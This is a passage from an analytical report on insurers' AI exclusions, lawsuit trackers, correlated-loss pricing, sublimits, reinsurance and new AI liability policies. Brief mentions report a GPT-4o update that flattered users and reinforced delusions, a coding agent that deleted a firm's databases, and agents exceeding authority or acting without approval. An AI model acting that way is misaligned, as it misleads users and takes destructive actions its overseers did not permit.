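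Around 40% of the filings that Insuraviews examined were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only for large losses. Suppose a firm has a $1 million general liability policy with no AI exclusion and a $5 million umbrella policy with one. A customer wins $3 million over an injury caused by a chatbot's advice. The general liability insurer pays $1 million and the firm must pay the other $2 million. The general liability policy would cover a $600,000 award in full, so the exclusion would not matter. Insuraviews' presenters expect exclusions to spread from umbrella and excess policies to the policies beneath them.

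### How many policies contain one

Joe Lam, who helped write ISO's forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin, the insurance lawyer, thought that adoption would probably follow the rise in filings, but that its extent might not be clear until policies came up for renewal.

Later reports suggest that most policies still have no AI exclusion. Rosanes (2026), in *Most carriers are silent on AI*, described the market in September as split on coverage, with no clear standard. Gallagher said in an article it updated in November that most policies neither expressly cover nor exclude AI risks. Hunton, whose lawyers advise policyholders, wrote of the "limited rollout of AI exclusions to date". Its description is more credible because a rapid rollout would bring its lawyers more work.

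Others say the change has already happened. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in, and that most companies don't know they have lost cover. Kenneally's company, DLTASKOP, aims to sell underwriters (the insurance staff who assess and price risks) the evidence they need to price AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) also describes exclusions spreading through general liability and E&O policies while most clients have not checked their cover.

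These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The United States has roughly six million firms with employees, so if only 2% of them had an AI exclusion, 120,000 firms would have lost some cover. Almost every policy would still have no wording on AI. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that most firms have lost cover.

Accounts of cyber insurance also differ. In *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*, Maschke, Nelson and Simek find cyber insurers "holding firm" while other kinds of policy change. The three are consultants who wrote mainly for lawyers buying cover for their own firms. According to National Law Review, however, insurers are already amending many cyber policies to exclude risks such as algorithmic bias and model manipulation.

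The two accounts may concern different losses. John Farley, who works on cyber insurance at Gallagher, says insurers generally confirm that they cover attacks in which criminals use AI, such as deepfake fraud. AI that fails to work as intended is a separate problem and can lead to claims under other policies. Excluding algorithmic bias from a cyber policy removes little coverage, because a rejected job applicant's claim would normally fall under employment practices insurance. An exclusion for model manipulation is more serious, because a bank would expect its cyber policy to pay if an intruder corrupted its fraud detection model.

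### What the surveys asked

In 2026 Gallagher asked insurance professionals, for the first time, whether the firms they insured had suffered economic losses or made claims because of AI-related risks. One in five said yes. This does not mean that a fifth of firms had such losses or claims, because a broker with 300 clients could answer yes if only one of them had, and two people who handled the same claim would both answer yes.

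Among the respondents who knew of losses, just over half said insurance had covered them in full, 44% said it had covered part, and 3% said the losses were uninsured. This is the most direct evidence available about gaps in cover, and it suggests that few losses have gone entirely unpaid so far. The 44% may not all reflect exclusions, because a deductible or a low limit can also leave a loss partly covered. Insurance professionals may also not hear of the worst cases, because a firm that knows its policy excludes a loss has little reason to tell its insurer.

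Gallagher surveyed businesses about their worries rather than their losses. In one survey of 1,250 companies, 57% named AI errors, misinformation and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as a key risk, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Legal and reputational harm followed at 56%, and data protection and privacy breaches at 55%.

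A survey by Munich Re and its subsidiary ERGO found that 63% of executives want to buy insurance against AI-related risks, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Munich Re sells AI cover, so it benefits if demand looks strong. The result is also little evidence of gaps in existing cover, because executives whose current policies would pay might still want that confirmed in writing, and respondents don't have to buy what they tell a survey they want.

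In Gallagher's *How is the insurance industry likely to respond to emerging AI-related exposures?*, 35% of respondents expected AI-specific exclusions, 40% expected new AI policies, and 40% expected specialized endorsements. Paige Cheasley, who leads Gallagher's technology practice in Canada, thinks insurers will hesitate to be the first to exclude AI from policies such as E&O and may wait to see what claims arrive. McMullin expects insurers to adopt exclusions quickly in most types of policy, though she also says that aggressive exclusions may make an insurer's policies harder to sell. If Cheasley is right, exclusions are rare partly because there have been few claims, and a run of large claims could change that within a year or two as policies renew.

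### Counting the lawsuits

Insurance articles often cite a count of lawsuits from Gallagher Re, Gallagher's reinsurance business. *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a paper Hill and Pocock wrote with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, counts more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. The number grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025, with growth of 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025.

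The lawsuit data come from Testudo, according to Insurance Insider US's *AI litigation up 137% in 2025*. Testudo sells liability cover for generative AI, and S&P Global reports that it scans US litigation data with its own software. It has a commercial reason to find many lawsuits, but also to count them carefully, because it uses the data to judge the risks it insures.

If the percentages refer to new lawsuits each year, a total of about 700 implies roughly 350 in 2025, 150 in 2024 and only about 30 in 2021. AI lawsuits could have risen 978% from such a small base and still be uncommon. For comparison, policyholders and insurers began more than 3,000 lawsuits over business liability cover in US federal courts in 2024, according to LexisNexis (2025).

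Patent infringement made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright infringement 11.2%, and "personal injury" 10.2%. Personal injury here means violations of privacy and misuse of personal data rather than physical harm. Together, these categories make up only a third of the cases. McMullin says that discrimination, consumer protection and securities claims have also been prominent in AI litigation.

Other trackers report very different totals. J.S. Held (2026), a consulting firm, had recorded 426 AI lawsuits by the end of June 2026. It counted 73 new ones in the first half of the year, which it says is 86% of the 2025 total. That implies about 85 in 2025. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* summarizes an analysis of 168 cases in federal district courts, including 94 from 2025. The litigation database kept by Armilla, which also sells AI insurance, has a chart of filings up to 2024 whose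 scale stops at 60 a year.

| Tracker | What it covers | Total | New in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testudo, in Hill and Pocock | US lawsuits related to generative AI, 2020 to 2025 | More than 700 | About 350, estimated from the growth rates |
| J.S. Held | AI lawsuits, to June 2026 | 426 | About 85 |
| AI Law Wiki | AI cases in federal district courts, to early 2026 | 168 | 94 |

The figures differ partly because a count of federal cases leaves out state courts, where many injury and consumer claims begin. The definition of "AI-related" probably matters more. One tracker might include a shareholder suit accusing a company of exaggerating its AI products, while another might include only cases in which an AI system caused harm. The direction of the figures is more reliable than their size. The federal count rose from 22 cases in 2024 to 94 in 2025, faster growth than Testudo found.

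The number of suits is also a poor guide to their cost. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School said in Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026) that AI cases made up a modest share of new investor class actions in the first half of 2026 but a disproportionately large share of the losses investors alleged. A few of these cases could be expensive for D&O insurers.

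### Why Marsh sees few claims

Lawsuits can increase while insurance claims remain as rare as Doyle told investors they were, partly because many of the lawsuits are against AI developers. OpenAI was a defendant in 71 of the 168 federal cases. Those cases all involve one company and its insurers, and a liability policy may treat several related suits as a single claim. They provide almost no information about the roofers, clinics and accountants whose policies Marsh is worried about.

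Many AI lawsuits also fall outside ordinary cover. The standard general liability policy excludes patent infringement and covers copyright infringement only in the policyholder's advertising. A developer accused of training its model on pirated books would therefore struggle to get a general liability insurer to pay, even without the generative AI exclusion CG 40 47.

Some firms never tell their insurer about a dispute. A shop whose chatbot promises a customer a $400 refund will probably pay it, because the amount is below the deductible and a claim might raise next year's premium. A larger firm might settle quietly for the same reasons. Neither case would appear in Testudo's count or in an insurer's records.

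Time explains more of the difference. On the estimate above, about half of the lawsuits Testudo found between 2020 and 2025 were filed in 2025. Most business suits take longer than a year to resolve, so insurers may have received notice of a claim, and even paid some legal bills, without yet paying damages. Doyle didn't say whether he meant claims that clients had reported or claims that insurers had paid.

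The biggest difficulty in counting AI claims is deciding what qualifies. Insurers record intrusions that AI speeds up under existing categories, and Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* predicts that they will do the same with AI-related fraud, negligent advice and discrimination. A claims handler who receives a malpractice suit has no reason to record that the doctor used an AI scribe if the policy covers the mistake either way.

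This may be why WTW, the broker that owns Willis, has a different impression from Doyle's. WTW says in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* that AI-related losses are already reaching insurers by several routes. WTW and Marsh could be labelling much the same claims differently.

Once a policy excludes claims involving AI, the insurer has a reason to ask whether the doctor used an AI scribe. The recorded number of AI claims could then rise sharply even if nothing had changed in the clinic. So we can't use the low counts from the years of silent cover to estimate how often insurers would rely on the new exclusions.

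The largest AI losses so far seem to fall mainly under policies with few such exclusions. Gallagher, citing a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says malicious people caused the overwhelming majority of AI incidents with direct losses above $1 million. Firms usually claim for fraud and hacking under crime and cyber policies. ISO's forms change general liability policies, so they would not affect most of these claims.

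Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026) find in *AI Litigation Roundup* that the first AI lawsuits were against model developers, but current ones increasingly involve organizations that use AI in hiring, customer service and other work. Copyright is still the largest category in their survey. If more ordinary firms are sued, more lawsuits will lead to claims on ordinary policies, and Doyle's remark could soon be out of date.

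### A rough estimate of the number of firms affected

Testudo's figures allow a rough calculation for the United States. The table assumes that six million firms have employees and that those with an exclusion are as likely as others to face an AI claim. It also assumes that the exclusion applies to every AI claim and that the old policy would have paid. One column uses 350 AI claims a year, about the number of lawsuits in 2025. The other uses ten times as many, to allow for disputes that never reach court and claims not labelled as AI.

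| Share of firms with an AI exclusion | Firms with the exclusion | Uninsured claims a year, if there are 350 AI claims | Uninsured claims a year, if there are 3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120,000 | 7 | 70 |
| 10% | 600,000 | 35 | 350 |
| 50% | 3,000,000 | 175 | 1,750 |

If the rollout is as limited as Hunton says, one of the first two rows probably best describes late 2026. In that case, Kenneally and Doyle could both be right, because hundreds of thousands of firms may have less cover than a year earlier while only a few dozen, or perhaps a few hundred, have an uninsured claim as a result.

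The assumptions introduce errors in both directions. The 350 lawsuits include many against AI developers and many that no ordinary policy would have covered, which makes the estimate too high. But Big I says insurers may reserve their filed exclusions for high-risk customers. If an insurer adds an AI exclusion to the policy of a company that lets agents handle payments, but not to that of a company that sells firewood, the exclusions will apply to more claims than estimated in the table.

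In construction, both the use of AI and insurers' permission to exclude it are growing quickly. In a ServiceTitan survey of more than 1,000 leaders of commercial contracting businesses, cited by Rosanes, 38% reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17% a year earlier. They used it most for estimating costs and managing bids. A wrong estimate, however, usually costs the contractor its own profit and doesn't lead to a liability claim. Trades Coverage found that 3,955 of its 4,078 records were for types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

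### What would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is the share of renewed policies that contain each exclusion, broken down by type of policy and size of firm. Insurers could produce it because every endorsement has a form number and each policy lists its endorsements, and state regulators could require them to report it. Marsh could also count the AI exclusions in its clients' policies at renewal and publish the results, which would be better evidence than its executives' general impression of the market.

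Figures for claims would need to show how many AI-related claims policyholders reported, how many insurers refused, and which clause they relied on for each refusal. Knowing the clause would separate refusals under the new exclusions from those under older ones.

Even then, it would be hard to say how risky AI is for the firms that use it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that insurers can't see which models their policyholders run, what they use them for or how they supervise them. An insurer that has paid ten AI claims doesn't know whether 500 or 50,000 of its customers use AI. It could ask about AI on application and claim forms, but a policyholder with a broad exclusion would have a strong incentive not to mention AI when describing a loss.

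## Why insurers want broad exclusions

An insurer that can't tell how many of its customers use AI has trouble deciding what to charge them. AIG, a large US insurer, told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that the chance of future claims would "likely increase over time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. W.R. Berkley and Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that the companies feared billions of dollars in liability claims.

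Insurers and their advisers give three main reasons for the exclusions. Insurers have no record of past AI losses to price from, one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of firms at once, and their current premiums don't include a charge for AI risk.

### No record of past losses

Insurers usually set premiums based on past claims by similar customers. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a broker that competes with Marsh, told a US Senate subcommittee that they can do this for many AI risks because the losses resemble those from hacking or employment disputes (*Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, 2025). He said insurers have too little data on some other risks, including deepfakes under crime policies, hallucinations under errors and omissions (E&O) policies, and faults in autonomous robots. Some insurers had responded with low sublimits or exclusions, such as an E&O exclusion for decisions made "solely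 or materially" by algorithms.

Mosaic, an insurer that sells specialist cover for AI-enhanced software, won't insure the output of large language models such as ChatGPT. It calls that output "a black box", Tom's Hardware reports. The refusal is fairly good evidence that the risk is hard to price, because Mosaic gives up premiums by not covering it.

Waiting for more data may not help insurers much. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of the tasks AI agents can finish alone is doubling roughly every four months. An underwriter would learn little about agents that make payments from five years of insurance claims involving chatbots that answered questions. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells cover for AI agents and so benefits when ordinary policies exclude them. The co-authors include people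 from insurers, AI developers and universities.

The same report describes how insurers priced the risk of nuclear accidents accurately by the 1970s, despite very little data. They employed engineers and inspected the plants. Insurers could test AI systems in a similar way, so a lack of claims data makes pricing harder but not impossible. Insurers that exclude AI also pay no AI claims, so they can't learn from them.

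Underwriters seemed fairly relaxed in a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's. Only 18% of responses described policyholders' management of AI risks as inadequate. Underwriters worried more about professional advice, where 58% thought a loss from an AI error might reach the policy's full limit. But no more than 19 people answered about any one scenario, so the 58% may represent only 11 people. Many also found the questions hard to answer. The survey covered single losses, so it doesn't show what would happen if thousands of firms had losses at once.

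### One failure, thousands of claims

Aon's Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, according to aicentral. But they can't price a mistake by an AI provider that leads to claims from thousands of its customers. As a broker, Aon would rather see its clients covered, so Kalinich has little reason to exaggerate the insurers' problem.

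Many related losses are worse for an insurer than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance every year of a $1 million loss caused by AI. On average, 100 firms have a loss each year, which costs the insurer $100 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the number of claims is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the insurer pays between $90 million and $110 million in about two years out of three.

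Now suppose all 10,000 firms rely on one AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs every firm $1 million. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The standard deviation is about $995 million, 100 times as high as before.

Insurers have to hold enough capital to survive a bad year. European rules require enough to cover a loss so large that it should happen only once in 200 years. With independent losses, that loss is about $126 million, so the insurer needs $26 million on top of the $100 million it collects to cover average losses. With the shared failure, it needs $9.9 billion on top of the same $100 million. If investors want a 10% return for putting that extra money at risk, each insured firm has to pay an additional $260 in the first case and $99,000 in the second.

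| | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | About $10 million | About $995 million |
| Once-in-200-years loss | About $126 million | $10 billion |
| Premium per firm, before expenses | About $10,260 | About $109,000 |

Few firms would pay $109,000 a year for $1 million of cover against a 1% risk. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion, without a numerical example, in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They think dependence on a few foundation models, the large models that other companies build products on, can't be insured in the ordinary way, mainly because the losses aren't independent and the premium would be too high.

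The example exaggerates the difference, because a large insurer also covers cars, houses and ships, and can use some of the same capital for all of them. But a $10 billion loss could bankrupt even a large insurer, so excluding AI also helps protect its other customers, including those that never used AI, from being left unpaid.

A single AI failure could plausibly affect many insured firms at once. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have more than 80% of the market for supplying foundation models to businesses. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and the company reversed it a week later. Insurers can limit their losses from hurricanes by covering buildings in different regions, but this doesn't work for AI. The Royal Gazette quotes a warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that AI failures can spread instantly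 across industries and borders.

Some features of the market reduce the danger. According to Trout and colleagues, AI providers run several models with different weaknesses, and most companies that build on them keep a backup from another provider. A backup is useful if a model goes offline, but much less so if the model gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

Many firms that use a faulty model would also avoid a loss. If 4,000 of the 10,000 firms used the model and a tenth of those each lost $1 million before the provider fixed it, the insurer would pay $400 million. Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company. The case for exclusions therefore depends heavily on how many firms share a model and how many of those would be harmed. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks even how many AI agents rely on the same three providers.

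### Premiums that leave out AI

Joe Lam of Verisk told Insurance Journal that an insurer has to be willing to accept a risk for the premium it collects. Without exclusions, he said, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". Verisk supplies the exclusions, so it benefits if insurers consider them essential. But if Lam is right, some firms would have to choose between a policy with an AI exclusion and no policy, and Marsh's comparison of policies that have exclusions with full cover would be misleading.

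Trout and colleagues say that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was silent cover, which insurers had not priced. Suppose a firm pays $10,000 for a policy and the insurer expects a profit of $500. The firm then starts using an AI agent that adds a 0.2% annual chance of a $1 million loss. The insurer's expected costs rise by $2,000, so it now expects to lose $1,500 on the policy.

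The insurer could charge the firm $2,000 more at the next renewal, but only if it knew that the firm uses an AI agent. If it raised every customer's premium, customers that don't use AI might leave for a cheaper insurer. The remaining customers would be riskier on average, and the insurer would have to raise its prices again. An exclusion avoids this and keeps the policy cheap for firms that don't use AI.

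This reason for exclusions should weaken over time, because insurers can ask about AI at each renewal and adjust their prices. McMullin expects some insurers to cover AI risks for an additional premium rather than exclude them.

### What the scenario models show

Insurers that cover hurricanes use computer models to simulate many possible storms and estimate the damage to the buildings they insure. Models of AI catastrophes are much less developed. In 2026, CyberCube, which sells models of cyber risk, urged other modellers to start including dependence on AI providers.

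In September 2026, *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum) set out CyberCube's own framework, which divides AI events into six families. One covers failures in the AI supply chain, such as an outage or a model being poisoned or suddenly withdrawn. The paper's example is Anthropic's Fable 5, which was available for three days in June before the US government forced its withdrawal. Anthropic released it again on 1 July. Insurers can use the framework's grid to mark which of their policies would cover each family, but the framework gives no loss totals.

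In July, Trout and colleagues wrote that the industry still needed formal scenarios with loss estimates, including the cost of an event expected once in 100 or 250 years. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper about pricing AI services with usage limits, attributes part of the difficulty of making such estimates to the absence of historical data on how strongly losses would move together in an AI catastrophe. Modellers have to use similar events instead, such as cloud outages and faulty software updates.

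One such event was an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025. Industry estimates put the losses at $5 billion to $15 billion, Insurance Business reports, and the reinsurer Munich Re cited the outage as evidence of systemic risk. The estimates may include uninsured losses. Cyber policies, for example, usually pay for lost income only after a waiting period of several hours.

Outages are also weak evidence about the risk that ISO's forms address. When a chatbot goes offline, the firms that use it lose money and claim on their cyber policies, but the chatbot is unlikely to injure or defame anyone. General liability insurers worry more about a model that keeps working and gives the same dangerous instructions to the customers of thousands of firms. The outage is better evidence for limiting cover in cyber policies than for adding CG 40 47 to general liability policies.

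### A sublimit for widespread events

An insurer that fears a shared failure could still cover isolated losses up to the full $1 million and set a sublimit of $100,000 per firm for widespread events. If the same failure caused losses at all 10,000 firms, the insurer would pay $1 billion instead of $10 billion.

The next table compares this with the alternatives. It assumes that the firms have $100 million of isolated AI losses every year, and that a shared failure would cost each of them another $1 million.

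| Policy | Insurer pays in an ordinary year | Insurer pays in the year of a shared failure | Firms pay in the year of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI exclusion | $100 million | $10.1 billion | $0 |
| $100,000 sublimit for widespread events | $100 million | $1.1 billion | $9 billion |
| Exclusion for widespread events | $100 million | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Broad AI exclusion | $0 | $0 | $10.1 billion |

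The broad exclusion protects the insurer from a catastrophe only slightly better than the exclusion for widespread events does. Its main additional effect is to leave about 100 firms a year with a $1 million bill for isolated losses, which the insurer could have covered for a premium of about $10,260 per firm.

Leung and colleagues also distinguish between these risks, and think hallucinations and model drift (a gradual decline in a model's accuracy) meet all the usual conditions for insurance. Working from public documents, they judged that Berkley's exclusion removes cover for 39 of the 55 AI threats they studied. They describe only one of the 55, dependence on a few foundation models, as a new problem for insurance.

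A sublimit helps policyholders much less in a catastrophe. It leaves the firms with $9 billion of losses, almost as much as if the insurer had excluded widespread events. Marsh could still fairly call that a gap in coverage.

The sublimit may not cap the insurer's costs at $1 billion either, because defence costs normally come on top of a general liability limit. If each of the 10,000 firms faced a lawsuit that cost $150,000 to defend, defence would add $1.5 billion and bring the insurer's total to $2.5 billion. To prevent this, the insurer would have to count defence costs toward the sublimit, and a firm could then use up its $100,000 before the case reached trial.

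### Deciding what counts as a widespread event

A hurricane has a name, a date and a measured wind speed, so insurers and policyholders can usually agree that it happened. Leung and colleagues point out that a model failure has no such outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. A provider's report of an outage may not match firms' actual losses.

A policy could define a widespread event as one fault in a model that causes losses at 50 or more firms. But suppose a model gets a tax rule wrong for eight months, and accountants who rely on it give clients bad advice. The insurer might pay the first 40 accountants in full before it discovers that their claims share a cause. Accountants who claimed later would get no more than $100,000 for the same mistake.

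It can also be unclear whether losses come from the same fault. All large language models sometimes invent facts. If 50 law firms use one model and each submits a different invented case to a court, the insurer could treat these as one event because the model's tendency to invent facts caused every loss. The law firms would say they had made 50 separate mistakes. If the insurer won, the sublimit would apply to ordinary hallucinations, and the firms would lose most of their cover for isolated errors.

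Trout and colleagues suggest excluding losses caused by failures of the foundation model, including hallucinations, outages and defects. This exclusion is broader than it needs to be, because a hallucination often harms only one firm. They admit that unless the customer has kept proper technical logs, it is often impossible to tell a hallucination from a mistake in how the customer set up the software, and they write that such exclusions will then "shift uncertainty from the policy form into the claims process".

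This is the "unbundling" problem that Studer described, and it is insurers' best argument for broad wording. Under a broad exclusion, the insurer doesn't have to use another company's records to prove that a fault at OpenAI or Google caused the loss. CyberCube's six families also affect many kinds of policy, so an insurer that tries to list every dangerous scenario in advance will probably miss some.

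An exclusion that applies only to faults in a model would not protect insurers from a change in the law. Trout and colleagues warn that one appeal court ruling could increase the liability of thousands of firms that use AI, even if their software worked as intended. They say unexpected legal changes contributed to the near-collapse of parts of the US liability insurance market in the 1980s.

### What reinsurers will accept

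Insurers pass on part of their largest losses to reinsurers. Suppose an insurer pays the first $200 million of losses from any event and its reinsurers pay the next $900 million. A shared failure that led to $1 billion in claims under the $100,000 sublimits would cost the insurer only $200 million. If the reinsurers exclude AI, the insurer has to pay the whole $1 billion. It may then add an AI exclusion to its customers' policies, even if it would otherwise have been willing to cover AI losses.

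Leung and colleagues say reinsurers can either treat a foundation model failure like a named storm and cover it up to a stated total, or exclude it and require insurers to buy separate cover. The first option would make it easier for insurers to offer sublimits. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to make insurers report their AI exposure and use targeted exclusions. But reinsurers face the same accumulation on a larger scale, because several of the insurers they cover may have customers that use the same model.

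### When related claims count as one

An insurer may have to decide whether repeated errors by an AI tool are one claim or many, much as it would with repeated intrusions like those at Hugging Face. Many policies have a clause that groups related claims, but Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at the British firm Slaughter and May, say this clause may be hard to apply to such errors under an E&O policy.

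Grouping claims together can help either the insurer or the policyholder. Suppose an accountancy firm's AI tool makes the same mistake for 30 clients. The firm's E&O policy pays up to $1 million per claim after a $100,000 deductible, and up to $10 million a year in total.

| Loss per client | Total loss | Insurer pays if there is one claim | Insurer pays if there are 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
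| $80,000 | $2.4 million | $1 million | $0 |
| $400,000 | $12 million | $1 million | $9 million |

When the accountancy firm and its insurer agree on the policy, neither knows whether it will prefer to count the clients' losses as one claim or as 30. If each client loses $80,000, the firm will want one claim, because each separate loss is below the deductible. If each loses $400,000, it will want 30 claims, because with one claim it would have to pay $11 million itself.

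These disputes can be very expensive. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the World Trade Center were one event or two. They suggest that policies covering AI should specify what links a group of losses, including whether similar hallucinations caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

Grouping one firm's claims does not solve the accumulation problem, because each of the 10,000 firms has its own policy with its own limit. Reinsurance contracts, however, can group losses from many policyholders. In the example above, the reinsurers pay $800 million if they accept that the 10,000 losses of $100,000 were one event. If they treat the losses as separate events, each falls far below $200 million and they pay nothing. An insurer could therefore tell the accountancy firm that its clients' losses were separate, while telling its reinsurers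 that similar losses across its own customers were one event.

Grouping also affects which year's policy applies. E&O policies often treat related claims as all made when the first one arrived. If the first of the 30 clients complained in 2025, when the accountancy firm's policy had no AI exclusion, that policy may cover the other 29 claims even if the firm's 2026 policy excludes AI. All 30 clients' losses would then share a single $1 million limit.

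## Whether replacement cover and narrower clauses close the gap

Marsh's third claim is that broad exclusions leave losses uninsured. That depends on what other cover a firm can buy and whether it can persuade its insurer to narrow the exclusion. Insurers have already moved one new risk, hacking, out of ordinary policies and into separate ones.

### How insurers separated cyber risk

Silent cyber cover was about as unpredictable as silent AI cover is now. In 2011 hackers stole customers' details from Sony's PlayStation network. Sony claimed under general liability policies that covered the publication of private material and didn't mention hackers. A New York judge ruled against Sony in 2014 because the hackers, rather than Sony, had disclosed the data. In 2016 a federal appeals court made Travelers defend a medical records company under similar wording, after patients found their files through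 a Google search.

In May 2014, ISO issued an exclusion that removes general liability cover for claims arising out of the disclosure of confidential or personal information, or out of the loss of electronic data. One version has a carve-back for bodily injury caused by lost data, which might help if a patient received the wrong drug because a hospital's records had been lost. ISO's AI forms have no such carve-back.

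In July 2019 Lloyd's of London told its insurers to state in each policy whether it covered losses from cyber events, and phased in the rule from January 2020. Insurers could comply by either covering or excluding the losses. A similar rule for AI would clear up much of the confusion that worries Doyle, but it could also widen the gap in cover, because insurers that have to choose may well exclude AI losses.

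Separate cyber policies had existed since the late 1990s, and the exclusions gave firms a reason to buy them. Insurers now collect roughly $15 billion a year in cyber premiums worldwide, but that is less than 1% of all property and liability premiums, and many small firms have no cyber policy.

Insurers have also never fully closed the gap between property and cyber cover. Many property policies exclude damage caused by a cyberattack, and many cyber policies exclude physical damage. If hackers wreck a factory's furnace, as they did at a German steel mill in 2014, the owner may not be covered by either policy.

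PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* and Hunton's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* both predict that AI will follow the same path as cyber risk. The history of cyber insurance is a good reason to expect separate AI policies, which have already appeared, but a weaker reason to expect those policies to cover everything the exclusions remove.

An intrusion is a distinct event in which somebody enters a system without permission, usually on a date that an investigator can establish. A firm that hasn't been hacked has no cyber claim. Insurers could therefore describe roughly the same event in the exclusion and in the new policy. AI, by contrast, is part of ordinary work. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* points out that the risk can come from employees' habits, suppliers' software and management decisions at firms that have never built an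 AI system. When a bookkeeper uses a chatbot 30 times a day, there is no event for an insurer to describe unless something goes wrong.

The difference is one of degree. Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether malware counted as warlike action, though the dispute concerned a single attack that everyone agreed had happened.

### The AI policies on sale

Munich Re, the German reinsurer, has sold AI cover since 2018, when it insured a fraud detection model. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes four forms of cover. One backs a guarantee that an AI vendor gives its customers, and another covers a firm's own losses when its AI underperforms. The third covers copyright suits, and the fourth covers lawsuits over discrimination or other harm. Munich Re offers limits of up to $50 million, according to a spokesman quoted in Hindustan Times.

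The guarantee pays for a shortfall in performance without anyone having to sue. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its software will stop 98% of attempted fraud at a bank. Criminals attempt $50 million of fraud in a year and the software stops 96%. The bank loses $2 million instead of the $1 million it expected, and the insurer pays the extra $1 million. It doesn't matter whether the model, the bank's data or a distracted employee caused the shortfall, so this cover avoids the "unbundling" that Studer thinks is impossible. But the cover works only where somebody can measure accuracy, and there is no agreed measure for a chatbot that talks to a roofer's customers.

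Mosaic, the insurer that won't cover the output of large language models, sells a version of this policy to AI vendors. The policy pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance, according to The Royal Gazette. Its limit is 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*).

Armilla's policy comes closest to a general replacement for the cover that the exclusions remove. In January, Armilla raised its maximum limit to $25 million and extended the policy to harms that general liability insurance traditionally covers (Armilla AI, 2026). The policy covers clients' financial losses from hallucinations, defamation by a chatbot, wrong decisions by agents, data leaks that don't involve a break-in, damage to other people's property, and investigations under AI laws. Armilla says its policy pays before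 a firm's traditional policies when both might cover a loss. Buyers have to let Armilla assess their AI systems.

Testudo's policy covers claims by third parties over what generative AI produces. Its limit is $9.25 million, after two more insurers agreed to share the risk, Atrium reports. Testudo designed the policy around ISO's new exclusions, but Big I says it covers claims made during the policy year, as errors and omissions policies do, rather than injuries that happen during it. If a chatbot's advice injures a customer in 2026 and the customer sues in 2028, a firm that dropped the policy in 2027 may have no cover. To stay covered, the firm would have to keep buying the policy for years after it stopped using the chatbot.

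The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with a safety standard for AI agents. Auditors try to make an agent fail, invent facts, leak data or do something dangerous, and the premium depends partly on how the agent performs, according to Fortune (2025). The policy can cover the firm that uses the agent as well as the vendor.

From 1 January 2027, Cowbell, a US cyber insurer, will offer a policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), an "AI Incident" triggers the policy. Such incidents include an AI tool exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data, producing inaccurate or unsafe output, or discriminating. The policy may reimburse money the firm can't recover and the usage charges an agent runs up when it gets stuck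 in a loop. It may also cover lawsuits over bodily injury, property damage, discrimination or copyright.

In one of Cowbell's examples, an agent that pays invoices misreads which ones have been approved and pays some of them twice, and a supplier goes bankrupt before returning the money. In another, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns with outdated rates and nobody checks them. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, notes that such losses can occur without any intrusion, so a cyber policy may not pay. A firm like PocketOS, whose coding agent used valid credentials to delete the company's databases, might have benefited from Cowbell's cover.

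| Policy | Pays when | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model performs worse than agreed; some forms also cover lawsuits | $50 million |
| Mosaic, with Munich Re | A vendor's system misses an agreed accuracy target | 15 million euros or dollars |
| Armilla | AI makes an error, produces harmful output, leaks data or causes property damage | $25 million |
| Testudo | A third party makes a claim over generative AI output | $9.25 million |
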